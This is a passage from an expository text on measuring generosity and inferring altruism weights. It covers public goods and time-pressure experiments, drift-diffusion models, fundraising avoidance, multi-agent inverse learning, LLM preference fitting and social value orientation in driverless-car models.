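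Conditional cooperators should react to what others contribute, while confused players should react to their own earnings. When experimenters gave 616 Swiss university students these two kinds of information separately, seeing their earnings made contributions fall faster, and seeing what others contributed had little or no effect. This favours confusion, at least as an explanation of the decline in contributions. It also raises doubt about the conditional cooperators, since someone who doesn't understand the game may copy the others because they seem to understand it.

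Confusion is less damaging to Margolis's theory than conditional cooperation is, because a player who misreads the payoffs is not applying the fair-share rule to the real game. But confusion leaves less giving for any theory of generosity to explain. If players contribute half the money in the pot by mistake, only the other half is evidence about W or a warm glow.

Misunderstandings of this kind also complicated all three tests that Margolis ran on old data in 2004. The project began as a paper called *Two Tests For "NSNX" Effects In Cooperation Experiments* and grew, with more results, to cover what Margolis called "three novel regularities" in how people play. The three successes are weaker evidence if each needs a separate account of how players understood the game, especially since the data existed before Margolis designed the tests.

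Ashley, Ball and Eckel drew a different conclusion from similar old data. In *Motives for Giving*, they reanalysed two classic public goods experiments, allowing for the possibility that players react differently when they have given more than the others than when they have given less. They found evidence that players dislike unequal outcomes, but little evidence of altruism, warm glow or matching what others give.

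## Do choices show two motives in conflict?

Two people might each give $10, one readily and the other after a struggle. Someone who wants to predict only the size of gifts has no reason to distinguish them. Etzioni took the struggle as a sign that pleasure and morality are separate, and Kavka modelled it as a game between two parties within the person. If people do have two competing valuations, the conflict might affect how long they take to choose or whether they try to avoid choosing.

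### Quick and slow choices

In 2012 the psychologist David Rand and two colleagues reported that people are more generous when they have to choose quickly. In one of their experiments, players in groups of four could keep their money or put it into a common project. Some had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Among players who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones contributed about 15 percentage points more.

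Rand's own explanation of this pattern does not need a second utility, even though the pattern looks like selfish calculation overruling a generous impulse. In everyday life people meet the same neighbours and colleagues again, so cooperation usually benefits them and becomes a habit. They bring the habit into a one-off game and drop it once they notice that it costs them money. On this account, both the habit and the calculation serve S.

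In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment. When everyone was counted, the hurried players contributed 0.4 points less than the others, whereas in the original data they had contributed 8.6 points more. When the researchers left out players who had missed the time limits, the hurried players again contributed more, by about 10 points. This excluded two thirds of the hurried players, who had answered too slowly, but only 7.5 percent of the others, who had answered too soon.

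Excluding people who miss the time limit can create such a gap even if hurrying changes nobody's choice. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and contribute 60 percent of their money, and the rest decide slowly and contribute 45 percent, whatever the time limit. The overall average is 50 percent. If a researcher drops the hurried players who were too slow, only the quick deciders remain in that group, and its average rises to 60 percent. The group that wasn't hurried still averages 50 percent, ten points lower.

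Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, describes another weakness of these experiments. The clock starts only on the decision screen, so players can think for as long as they like while reading the instructions.

Rand defended the claim that intuition favors cooperation in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), which combined 67 studies that had used time limits, distracting tasks and other ways of making people rely on intuition. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found an effect of 2.2 points, a little over a third of Rand's main figure. Even this smaller effect depended on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason, which raised contributions by about 15 points. Players may have taken that instruction as a request to be nice. Without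 those six experiments, the effect was 1 point and not statistically significant. A single experiment would need about 50,000 players to detect an effect of that size reliably.

The results for simple giving are similar. Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2018), in *Altruism, fast and slow*, combined 22 studies with more than 12,000 people and found an overall effect very close to zero. A newer meta-analysis, Capraro's *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (2024), concludes that intuition favours rules of thumb linked to self-preservation: avoiding being harmed, avoiding harming others, especially when doing so is risky, and disliking having less than others. None of these is a general urge to be generous, and avoiding harming others is not simply selfish. So studies using time limits have not shown a fast G restrained by a slow S, or the reverse.

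### One sum, collected over time

Generous choices often take longer than selfish ones, even without a time limit. A struggle against selfishness could explain the delay, but Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015) showed in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications* that a single weighted sum can also produce it.

In one study, 51 men each made 180 choices in a brain scanner. Each time, a man saw a proposed payment for himself and another for an anonymous partner, and could accept both or reject them in favour of $50 for each of them. One payment was always above $50 and the other below, so his interests always conflicted with his partner's. The men made the generous choice 21 percent of the time.

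In the model, the value of accepting is

V = w_self × (own payment − 50) + w_other × (partner's payment − 50)

The man does not read this value off exactly. He gets a noisy impression of it at each moment and keeps a running total R, which starts at zero:

R now = R a moment ago + V + noise

He accepts if R reaches an upper barrier and rejects if it reaches a lower one. The gap between the barriers can narrow over time so that close decisions do not go on forever. His response time is the time R takes to reach a barrier, plus a fixed period for reading the amounts and pressing the button.

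The average weights were 0.006 on a man's own dollars and 0.001 on his partner's. With these weights, a proposal of $20 for him and $90 for his partner has a V of −0.18 + 0.04 = −0.14, and he will nearly always reject it. A proposal of $45 for him and $75 for his partner has a V of −0.03 + 0.025 = −0.005. He is almost indifferent to it, so his choice depends largely on the noise.

A simplified version explains the timing. Suppose R moves up or down one point at a time between fixed barriers at 3 and −3, and moves down 80 percent of the time for the first proposal and 55 percent of the time for the second.

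| Proposal | Chance that he accepts | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| $20 for him, $90 for his partner | 1.5% | 4.8 |
| $45 for him, $75 for his partner | 35% | 8.8 |

For each proposal, he takes as long on average to accept as to reject. But nearly all his generous choices are responses to the second proposal, which takes longer whichever way he decides because the decision is close. So if he sees both proposals equally often, his generous choices take 8.6 moves on average and his selfish ones 6.4.

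In the experiment, generous choices took 2.30 seconds on average and selfish ones 2.13, with a smaller gap for more generous men. The model predicts both patterns. For someone who puts a high weight on other people, selfish choices should be slower because they are the ones where the options are close in value. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis covering 5,232 people, found that cooperation was associated with slower responses among self-interested people and faster ones among prosocial people. This reversal would not obviously occur if everyone had to restrain the same selfish impulse.

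In this model, time pressure may also affect giving in another way. A hurried man has to decide on less evidence, which amounts to moving the barriers closer. With barriers at 2 and −2, he accepts the first proposal about 6 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. His weights have not changed, but he gives more because he makes more mistakes, and most of the mistakes he can make are generous.

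Mistakes are probably not the whole effect of hurrying, since they should usually make choices depend less on a person's values. *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* (2025) found that time pressure strengthened the link between people's general concern for others and their choices. It also widened the difference in generosity between games where the partner could refuse an unfair split and games where the partner could not. Both effects were small. As the title suggests, people who are short of time may look first at whatever matters most to them.

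### Separate signals in the brain

Hutcherson and colleagues did find something like two valuations in the brain scans. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, rose with a man's own payment, and activity near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes rose with his partner's. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded to both payments and to how much he liked the proposal overall. This looks like an S and something close to a G, added together at a fixed weight.

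Other researchers had seen more activity in two of these regions during generous choices and had taken it to mean that people were suppressing a selfish urge, or that they found giving rewarding. In this experiment, the extra activity was about as large as the model predicted from the longer decision times alone. Once the researchers accounted for this, no significant difference remained.

They also suspected that many generous choices were mistakes. On average, 49 percent of generous choices were wrong by each man's fitted weights, compared with 10 percent of selfish ones. To test this, the experimenters reversed 40 percent of choices at random, and the men knew this would happen. A brain region that responds to good outcomes responded more favourably to a reversal after a generous choice than after a selfish one, as if the men were relieved.

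A man who had given reluctantly, to avoid looking mean, might be just as relieved to get his money back. The model has no term for that motive, so it would classify his gift as a mistake. It also fitted choices worst when accepting meant a sacrifice. The fit improved when the weights could differ depending on whether the chooser was ahead of or behind the partner, though a single function that includes a dislike of being behind can do the same.

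Later models let the weights vary more. *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* (2025) fits separate weights for six kinds of recipient, according to how deserving and how needy they are. A needy recipient can get a higher weight even if the trading rule hasn't changed. A dollar does more good for someone who needs it, so G' is higher and W can stay the same.

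A model in which a quick selfish system competes with a slower generous one makes different predictions from a model with one fixed sum. An appendix called *Model comparison to dual-process accounts* describes models in which the person's own payoff drives the running total, R, at first and the other person's takes over later. An experimenter could test these by interrupting people at different times and making them answer immediately. Suppose a man usually accepts an offer that costs him money. If one fixed sum drives R, his chance of accepting should rise steadily from one half as he gets more time. If selfish evidence comes first, his chance should drop below one half and then rise. But the drop might occur only because he reads his own payment first.

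### Avoiding the question

Evidence from door-to-door fundraising is harder to fit into a weighted sum of payoffs. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent collectors to 7,668 households around Chicago on behalf of either a local children's hospital or a little-known charity from another state. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

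Consider someone who cares only about how much money she keeps and how much the charity gets. A collector gives her an easy way to donate, and she can still say no and end up exactly where she would have been without the visit. At worst she loses a minute at the door. If she would like to give, she should try to be at home. Adding G and a fair-share rule changes nothing, because the same W applies whether she is deciding to answer the door or to open her purse. (A self-interested party who expected a generous one to take over on the doorstep would have a reason to hide.)

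Without a flyer, 41 percent of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box reduced it by almost a quarter. The plain flyer did not reduce the number of gifts, but the flyer with the box cut it by 28 percent for the hospital and 40 percent for the other charity. Nearly all of the drop was in gifts of $10 or less. People who merely disliked talking to collectors could have given by post or online, but only one household did.

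These percentages are based on few gifts. Only 5 to 7 percent of households gave without a flyer, so the box reduced the share that gave by about two percentage points. According to the registry entry for the study, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, 1,070 households got the flyer with the box, so a drop of two points means about 20 fewer donors.

DellaVigna and colleagues explained the results with one utility function:

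U = u(money kept) + a × v(gift) − s(gift)

Here a is how much the person cares about giving to this charity, and s is the discomfort of giving little or nothing when asked in person. The discomfort is greatest when the person gives nothing, falls as the gift grows, and is zero for anyone who is not at home. They estimated that refusing the hospital's collector was about as unpleasant for a person as losing $3.75.

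Suppose this discomfort falls steadily as the gift grows, reaching zero at $10, and a woman values each dollar she gives the hospital at 70 cents. Giving $10 leaves her $3 worse off than if no collector had come, while refusing leaves her $3.75 worse off. She therefore gives $10, but would have paid up to $3 to avoid the visit. By the study's estimates, half of the donors would rather have avoided the collector.

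Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let participants either divide $10 with a stranger or leave the game quietly with $9, in which case the stranger got nothing and never heard about the game. About a third left. No weights on S and G can explain this, because keeping all $10 is better for a selfish person than leaving with $9, and keeping $9 while giving the stranger $1 is better for anyone who cares about the stranger at all. Few people paid to leave when the stranger would never learn where any money came from, and moral licensing also seemed to depend on an audience.

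People may share money in a game they have to play even if they would rather avoid the game. In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006) found that 74 percent of people shared when they had to play a sharing game, but less than a third did when they could avoid it. When the experimenters paid people to enter, the total amount shared went up, but those who entered shared less on average. An altruism weight estimated only from the compulsory game would greatly overstate how much people who prefer to avoid the game want their partners to have money.

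A single utility function can therefore account for avoidance, but only if it includes whether somebody asked and whether that person will find out the answer, as well as who gets what. The shame model also went beyond who gets what, by making the value of a menu depend on its most generous option.

### The name of the game

In experiments published in 2004, the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma called either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, and about one third in the first round of the Wall Street Game. Dormitory advisers had nominated some students as especially likely to cooperate and others as especially likely to defect, but the two groups behaved much alike.

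The word "community" could increase cooperation by putting more weight on G or by changing what players expect from each other. Suppose both players get $4 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets $5 while the other gets nothing. For one player, each dollar she is ahead reduces the value of an outcome by 50 cents, and each dollar she is behind reduces it by 20 cents. If her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth $4 to her and defecting is worth $5 − $2.50 = $2.50. If her partner defects, cooperating is worth −$1 and defecting is worth $1. She therefore cooperates if she thinks the chance that her partner will cooperate is above four in seven, or about 57 percent. A name that raises her estimate from 40 to 70 percent leads her to cooperate instead of defect without changing her utility function.

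The economist Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues tested this explanation in Sweden in 2012, calling the game either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. When both players chose at the same time, they cooperated more under the first name. The difference disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move, or when only one player had a choice. If the name made people care more about their partners, it should have raised cooperation in those versions too. So the effect seems to come from expectations about what the partner will do, and a single utility function with fixed weights can account for it.

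Expectations can't explain every effect of wording. In Capraro and Perc's example, the responders already knew the proposer's offer, but the wording still affected how often they refused it.

### A cost of refusing or a change of weight

People who give more when someone is watching could be avoiding the discomfort of refusing, or the audience could temporarily lead them to put more weight on the recipient's interests relative to their own. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how much good a gift does.

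Suppose a man can give up some money so that a partner receives a fixed sum. In private, a dollar for the partner is worth 20 cents to him. The table shows the most he would give up in private and the most he would give up when the partner will learn what he chose.

| | Partner would get $10 | Partner would get $40 |
|---|---|---|
| In private | $2 | $8 |
| Partner will know, and refusing feels like losing $4 | $6 | $12 |
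| Partner will know, and the weight rises to 60 cents | $6 | $24 |

The two explanations predict the same choice when $10 is at stake but different choices with $40. The partner makes no decision, so expectations about the partner's behaviour cannot affect the choice.

This isn't enough if refusing feels worse the more the partner loses by it. A discomfort of 40 cents for each dollar the partner misses would produce the same figures as the higher weight. The experimenter also needs choices where the man would refuse with or without an audience, such as giving up $30 so that the partner gets $40. Before the man chooses, the experimenter asks how much he would pay to keep his choice private. If refusing in front of an audience is uncomfortable, he should pay up to $16, even though privacy won't change what he does. If the audience only changes the weight he gives the partner's money, he should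 pay nothing, because he will keep his $30 either way.

The Chicago study offers a hint of the answer. About 12 percent of households offered the opt-out box ticked it, but the share that gave fell by only two percentage points. Even allowing for those who would have been out, most of the people who ticked it would probably have refused the collector. If the visit would only have changed the weight they gave each motive, and they would still have refused, they had no reason to avoid it. But they may simply have wanted not to be disturbed, so the experiment should sell people privacy rather than an escape from the visit.

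## Can both functions be recovered from what people do?

An experimenter can often tell two motives apart by varying conditions such as who will find out about a gift and how much good it does. A preference learner usually has to work with whatever choices people have made, and those choices may be equally consistent with very different motives.

Suppose Ann gives up $10 so that a stranger gets $30. She may be a kind person who values money, or a rather selfish person to whom $10 means little. To compare the two on one scale, let an hour of free time be worth 10 units of utility to Ann in either case, and let a dollar be worth 1 unit to the stranger. If Ann is kind, she gets 1 unit from each dollar of her own and puts a weight of 0.5 on the stranger's utility, so she gives up 10 units for 15. If she is selfish, she gets only 0.1 units from each dollar and puts a weight of 0.05 on the stranger's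 utility, so she still gives, trading 1 unit for 1.5.

### Prices, menus and partners

Changing the price of giving narrows the possibilities but doesn't separate the two Anns. Both give whenever the stranger gets more than $2 for each dollar they give up, so even a thousand such offers would reveal only that ratio. A request for her time is more informative. If an hour of her work would bring the stranger $30, the kind Ann agrees because she gives up 10 units and gains 15, while the selfish Ann refuses because she would give up 10 and gain only 1.5.

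Menus chosen in advance are another kind of evidence. Jones's choice of menu, for example, revealed a norm that her public choices concealed. A third kind comes from observing the same person with different partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out when these observations make both a person's own rewards and their altruism weight identifiable, meaning the data determine them up to differences that do not matter.

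In their model, the reward that agent i pursues is

R_i = r_i + λ_i × (average of r_k over the other members of the group)

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, which is similar to S, and λ_i is the altruism weight. An agent with λ_i = 0 is selfish, one with λ_i = 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and one with a negative λ_i wants the others to do badly. The average of the others' rewards takes the place of G, but it depends on what the others themselves want, whereas Margolis's G is the chooser's opinion of what is good for the group.

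### Why one group is not enough

In the model Villin and Dimitrakakis study, agents play a game that moves from one situation to another, and an observer sees their moves but not their rewards. Each agent chooses actions by a softmax rule based on their long-run value. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the observer sees only one group, many different sets of the agents' own rewards fit the moves equally well, even when the observer already knows every altruism weight.

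For example, Ann always leaves an onion on the table, and her partner Ben always carries it to the pot. She could want onions on the table or onions in the pot, and her actions with Ben don't show which. If she later works with Carol, who ignores the table, the two wishes lead to different actions, because Ann will carry the onions to the pot herself if she wants them there.

A change of partner helps only if it changes what the agent's actions lead to, which the proof states as a rank condition. For each action and each of the two groups, the observer records the probability that the action leads from any situation to any other, given how the partners behave. These probabilities go into one matrix with two columns for every situation in the game. Only one column may be redundant, so in a game with 100 situations the matrix has 200 columns and must have a rank of 199. One redundant column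 is unavoidable because adding the same constant to all of an agent's rewards never changes its behaviour.

If a selfish agent appears in two groups that meet the condition, the observer can work out the agent's own rewards completely, apart from that constant. If the agent cares about the others, some doubt remains until the observer has worked out their rewards too, so every agent has to appear in two suitable groups. With one more agent than the game needs, three groups are enough in the best case, because each group leaves out one agent, and three groups that each leave out a different agent include everyone at least twice.

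The same data also determine the altruism weights. If the observer doubles the estimate of Ann's weight, halving the estimate of Ben's rewards keeps Ann's predicted choices the same, but it also predicts that Ben will choose less consistently than he does. The observer could instead adjust the estimate of Ann's own rewards, but the adjustment that cancels the change when she is with Ben fails when she is with Carol.

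This argument depends on Ann and Ben being equally consistent, which the model assumes. If Ann follows her rewards twice as consistently as Ben does, an observer who assumes they are equally consistent will overestimate the size of her rewards compared with his, and will put her altruism weight at double its true value. The assumption therefore lets the observer compare two people's utilities, which Arrow thought made no sense. In the tests that follow, every agent's own rewards also lie between 0 and 1, which gives the observer a second way to put different agents' rewards on one scale.

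### Random games and a shared kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on randomly generated games with 512 situations and three players drawn from four agents. Their best method first estimates how each agent plays in each group. It then searches for each agent's own rewards and altruism weight that would make this play close to a softmax response to the other agents. They also ran a test on a small version of the video game Overcooked, in which two of three chefs work together at a time. One chef wanted to deliver soups, one to cook them and one to do both. All three were slightly hostile, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0.

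The table gives errors on a scale where random guessing scores 1. All methods had the same total amount of data. The existing method, MAMQL, can use only one group.

| | Random games: altruism weight | Kitchen: altruism weight | Kitchen: own rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Best method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 | 0.225 |
| MAMQL, one group | 0.855 | 0.080 | 0.330 |

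Spreading the same data over several groups improved the estimates a lot, but it mattered less for a slower method that computes the agents' equilibrium directly. In the random games, that method's error for the altruism weight was 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. So one group can sometimes be enough in practice, although the method did worse in games with four players. The kitchen figures for the altruism weight look better than they are, because the search allowed weights from −5 to 5 while the chefs' true weights differed by at most 0.25. An error that is tiny on this scale may still be too large to identify the least hostile chef.

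One chef was then replaced with a machine that pursues the estimated rewards with any altruism weight the designer chooses. When the machine used estimates from all three pairs, a higher weight made the human-like partner better off, almost exactly as it would have with the true rewards. When it used MAMQL's estimates, a higher weight did not help the partner and sometimes harmed it.

Ann's choices depend on her altruism weight multiplied by Ben's reward. Suppose Ben values a clear path to the pot at 1 and Ann's weight is −0.25. She then acts as though his clear path were worth −0.25 to her, and gets in his way. An observer who concludes that her weight is +0.25 and that Ben values a clear path at −1 gets the same product and predicts the same behaviour from her. But if a designer builds a machine from these estimates and raises the weight to 1 to make it a kinder partner, the machine will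 block Ben's path, and will value doing so four times as much as Ann did. The observer would normally notice so large a mistake from Ben's own movements, but could miss smaller mistakes of the same kind after seeing only one pair.

The proof also assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, which is reasonable for old colleagues but much less so for strangers. Most importantly for Margolis, it assumes that each altruism weight is fixed across partners and over time. Under the fair-share rule, the weight changes with each gift. Suppose Smith gives $20 to Ann's cause on Monday and nothing to Ben's on Tuesday because he has already done his part. A learner that assumes a fixed weight must explain the difference some other way, perhaps by inferring that Ben's cause is worth less.

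### Where concern for others goes when its term is missing

An observer also has to decide which terms to put in the function. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2026), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared 526 utility functions built by switching 17 features on or off. Their data came from 73 students who repeatedly chose between two ways of paying themselves and another student. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible choices. The students also predicted one another's choices.

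The random payoffs solve a problem with the usual experiment, in which people divide a fixed sum. In that experiment, different motives can predict the same choices. Suppose Dana values each of her partner's points at 1.2 of her own, while Eve cares about her partner's points only when she is ahead of them, and then loses 0.6 for every point of the gap. If the options are 5 points for herself and 1 for her partner, or 4 and 2, each prefers the second by a margin of 0.2. Giving up a point while ahead always gives the partner one point and shrinks the gap by two, so the two motives predict the same choice. Their predictions differ when the partner is ahead. If the options are 3 and 4, or 2 and 5, Dana gives up another point, but Eve does not.

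To choose among the functions, Stanley and colleagues used a score called BIC, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The best function for option A, when the alternative is B, was

U(A) = a × (own gain)^p + b × (other's gain)^q − α × (amount behind)^r − β × (amount ahead)^r

Each person's gain is what they get from A minus what they would get from B. This function has four weights and three exponents. The exponents allow the effect of an amount to grow faster or slower than the amount itself. Six well-known functions from the earlier literature all ranked 255th or lower.

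Leaving out the term for the other person's gain worsened the fit by about 442 points; a difference of 10 usually counts as decisive. The inequality terms then pick up the concern for others, so the function would describe Dana as someone who dislikes being ahead. It would wrongly predict that she stops giving once her partner has more than she does.

Even with all the terms included, most of the students' concern for others unexpectedly appeared in the weight on being ahead. The average weights were 0.68 on their own gain, only 0.05 on the other's gain (b), and 0.26 on being ahead. A learner that took b alone as the altruism weight would treat these students as almost indifferent to others, although many of them gave up points to someone who had fewer. A third of them had a negative b. Among 30 students who put positive weight on both gains, Stanley and colleagues report that people weighted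 their own about nine times as heavily, but this is an average of ratios, which a few very selfish people can push up. On average, these students put 76 percent of the weight on their own gain, a ratio of about three to one.

The parameters of the best-fitting function are also harder to recover than those of a simple one. In simulations with known weights and 60 choices per person, the correlation between the true and estimated values was 0.97 for a function with one parameter and averaged 0.63 for the best-fitting function. For the latter, it was above 0.8 for a and b but only about 0.4 for two of the exponents. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two functions instead of one, the second, which counts payoffs as gains or losses from the midpoint of 3, fitted 37 of the 73 students better. As with the two Anns, the choices also give more information about the ratios between the weights than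 about their sizes.

The students played for points and earned course credit, and they knew they might meet the same partner again. So some of their generosity and some of their spite may have been meant to influence later rounds.

### Preferences and mistakes

An observer can also confuse what people want with how well they pursue it. Someone who takes too many fish from a shared lake may not care about the other fishers, or may not have thought about next year. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate both preferences and decision-making ability at once. They studied three language models. Because these models can answer the same question many times and take on a described set of values, researchers have something to check the estimates against.

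The models played three games with a partner that followed a fixed rule. In one they contributed to a public good, in another they contributed to prevent a collective loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource that could run out. The experimenters told the models the partner's rule, so that wrong guesses about the partner would not look like preferences. The fitted utility function was, apart from a constant,

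U = m × [(1 − a) × own total + a × partner's total] − e × (gap between the totals) + v × (effect on the environment)

Here, *a* is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. Five more numbers describe how the model turns these preferences into moves: how reliably it picks the better option, how steeply it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random.

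The method distinguished large differences in values well. When the instructions implied an a of 0, the average estimate from the games was 0.05, and when they implied an a of 1, it was 0.93. The method did much worse with small differences, as instructions that implied an m of one third and an m of one half produced nearly the same average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. Estimates also varied between games. For models told to care only about the environment, the estimate of v averaged 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.42 in the one about a shared resource.

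Such gaps would appear if a model misapplied its instructions or if the method estimated the model's behaviour incorrectly. Abels and colleagues therefore tested their estimates on choices they had left out of the fit. The estimates predicted these choices better than the intended values did, even when the researchers re-estimated the five behavioural numbers to suit the intended values. So at least some of the gaps reflect what the models did.

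The result hardest to reconcile with a single altruism weight came from models given no instructions about values. In 15 simpler choice tasks, such as dividing money, their choices gave the partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but in all three games the altruism weight *a* was close to zero. The difference remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so short-sighted planning cannot explain all of it. Abels and colleagues also say that fitting preferences and mistakes together "does not establish a unique separation" between them.

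### Sharing onions

An experiment on helping raises some of these problems in human subjects. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023) first described it, and *Culturally-attuned AI* is the published version. In the experiment, 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States played a cooking game beside a computer-controlled chef. Each cook scored points for their own soups. The human began on the side where onions were close to the stove, while the other chef had to walk much further to get them. The other chef called for help when passing a counter between the two kitchens. Leaving an onion on that counter helped the other chef but took time away from the player's own soups.

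In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The difference is moderate, and a player's ethnic group is a weak guide to how much that player shared. Ethnic group, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8 percent of the variation in sharing.

Oliveira and colleagues then fitted a reward function to each group's play. Both functions assigned a high value to onions in the pot, but the Latino players' function assigned a higher value to an onion on the shared counter than the other group's did. Programs based on these functions differed in the same direction as the players. The published version reports that the functions also carried over to new kitchen layouts and to a different task that involved helping.

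The fitted function may be enough to predict who will share, but it does not separate S from concern for the other chef. A player might leave an onion on the counter because they want the other chef to do well, because they think sharing is right, or because they want the calls for help to stop. In each case, the fitted function assigns a value to an onion on the counter. The game could separate these motives if some of the other chefs called for help they did not need, and others needed help but did not call.

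Players' behaviour in the experiment also changed with their history. In the second round they moved to the harder side, where the computer gave onions to a random half of them. Back on the easier side in the third round, those who had received help shared more than they had at first, while the others shared about as much as before. A fixed reward function that depends only on the state of the kitchen cannot describe this change. But the change depended on what players had received, which fits reciprocity better than Margolis's rule.

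### A weight that depends on past giving

None of these methods could detect the fair-share rule as they stand, because each fits weights that stay the same throughout. Some would attribute its effects to something else. If a fair-share giver contributed in one round and held back in the next, the method of Abels and colleagues could attribute the change to a tendency not to repeat the last move, which it counts as part of how a player makes decisions and not as a preference. It could also attribute the change to the gap between the players' totals, because someone who dislikes being ahead will give less once giving has narrowed that gap.

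Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, also point out that methods that choose each question based on earlier answers commonly assume that people's preferences are stable and do not depend on the order of the questions. In their simulations, when preferences changed drastically and each case had many features, choosing questions this way worked no better than choosing them at random, and sometimes worse. If the gifts were real, a fair-share giver's answers would depend on the order of the questions.

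A learner could include a running total of past gifts and let the altruism weight vary with it. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest something similar for future work, although their proof would not cover it. The data would then need to include people who differ in past giving but not in generosity. Records of ordinary donations rarely include such people, because those who have given most are usually the most generous.

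An experimenter could create the difference by random assignment. Suppose Smith has $100 and agrees to give $10 of it to a large charity. A random draw then decides whether the gift goes through, is cancelled and the $10 returned to him, or is cancelled and the $10 lost with no benefit to anyone. A second large charity, which does as much good per dollar, then asks him for money. The table shows how much he would give it under the earlier worked examples. The fixed weight is set at W = 0.8 so that he would also give $20 out of $100.

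| | Gift goes through ($90 left) | Smith loses the $10 ($90 left) | Smith gets the $10 back ($100 left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-share rule | $10 | $16.80 | $20 |
| Warm glow from his total giving | $10 | $17.20 | $20 |
| Warm glow from each separate gift | $17.20 | $17.20 | $20 |
| Fixed weight | $10 | $10 | $20 |

The first two columns are the most important because Smith has $90 in both and differs only in what he has already given. If people give less in the first case than in the second, their past giving affects what they give now. Comparing the first and third columns would not show this, because every row predicts a smaller gift when Smith has less money. Using a large charity in both cases also rules out the explanation based on the gap, since $10 hardly changes how much the charity has.

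The experiment could not distinguish the fair-share rule from a warm glow that depends on total giving, because their predictions differ by only 40 cents. Distinguishing them would take much larger sums, as in the earlier comparison of the two models. It is also somewhat unclear what the draw changes, because Smith agreed to give in all three cases and may feel that he has done his part even if the money never arrived. A fourth group, from whom the experimenter takes $10 for the charity without asking, would show whether the spending or the willingness counts.

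If gifts to the second charity had a standard deviation of $20, the experimenter would need about 130 people in each of the first two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $7. Records of successive donations show little sign that one gift reduces the next, so the true difference may be much smaller. For the same chance of detecting a difference of $2, the experimenter would need nearly 1,600 people in each group.

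## Preference learners built with two functions

Several research groups have built learners that represent a person's own interests separately from other people's interests or from moral rules. The designs differ mainly in how they trade off the two, and the simplest method is a weighted sum.

### A driver's balance as an angle

A driverless car turning left across traffic has to predict whether an oncoming driver will slow down for it. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, make the prediction by estimating how much the driver cares about other drivers. They write a driver's utility as

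g = cos(φ) × r_self + sin(φ) × r_other

where r_self is the driver's own reward from progress, comfort and safety, and r_other is the other driver's reward. The angle φ, which psychologists call social value orientation, sets the balance. A driver at 0° counts only their own reward, one at 45° counts both equally, and one at 90° counts only the other's. A driver at −45° wants to do better than the other. The angle carries the same information as an altruism weight, except that it also covers a driver who puts no weight on their own reward.

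Suppose a driver loses 2 units of reward by letting another car in, and the other driver gains 5. The first driver lets the car in if 5 × sin(φ) is more than 2 × cos(φ), which is true when φ is above about 22°.

Schwarting and colleagues first learned the reward functions from recordings of traffic on a Los Angeles highway, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for the rewards that would make the recorded behaviour most probable. To estimate a driver's angle, their program predicts the path the driver would take at each possible angle, assuming all drivers respond to one another as well as they can. It then gives the most weight to the angle whose predicted path is closest to the path the driver actually took.

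They tested the program on 92 merges. The table gives the squared error in predicted position, relative to a program in which each driver treats the other cars as moving obstacles.

| How the program models drivers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Each plans alone | 1.00 |
| They respond to one another, all selfishly | 0.95 |
| They respond to one another, with the best constant angle for each merge | 0.82 |
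| They respond to one another, with an angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.75 |

The paper's reported 25 percent improvement therefore comes from a weight that can change within seconds, while a constant weight gives 18 percent. In one merge, a driver at first left no gap, dropped back to let the other car in, then closed up again. The estimated angle went from selfish to generous and back. The driver's values can hardly have changed twice in a few seconds, so the angle probably reflected something the reward functions left out, such as when the driver noticed the other car. It can improve predictions this way without measuring anyone's concern for others.

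The estimate also means little unless the drivers affect each other. In a simulation with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was poor until the two cars came close, quickly became accurate, and grew inaccurate again after the merge. On the real highway, merging drivers seemed more competitive than the others. This may reflect the demands of merging more than the drivers' own preferences, since every driver has to merge sometimes.

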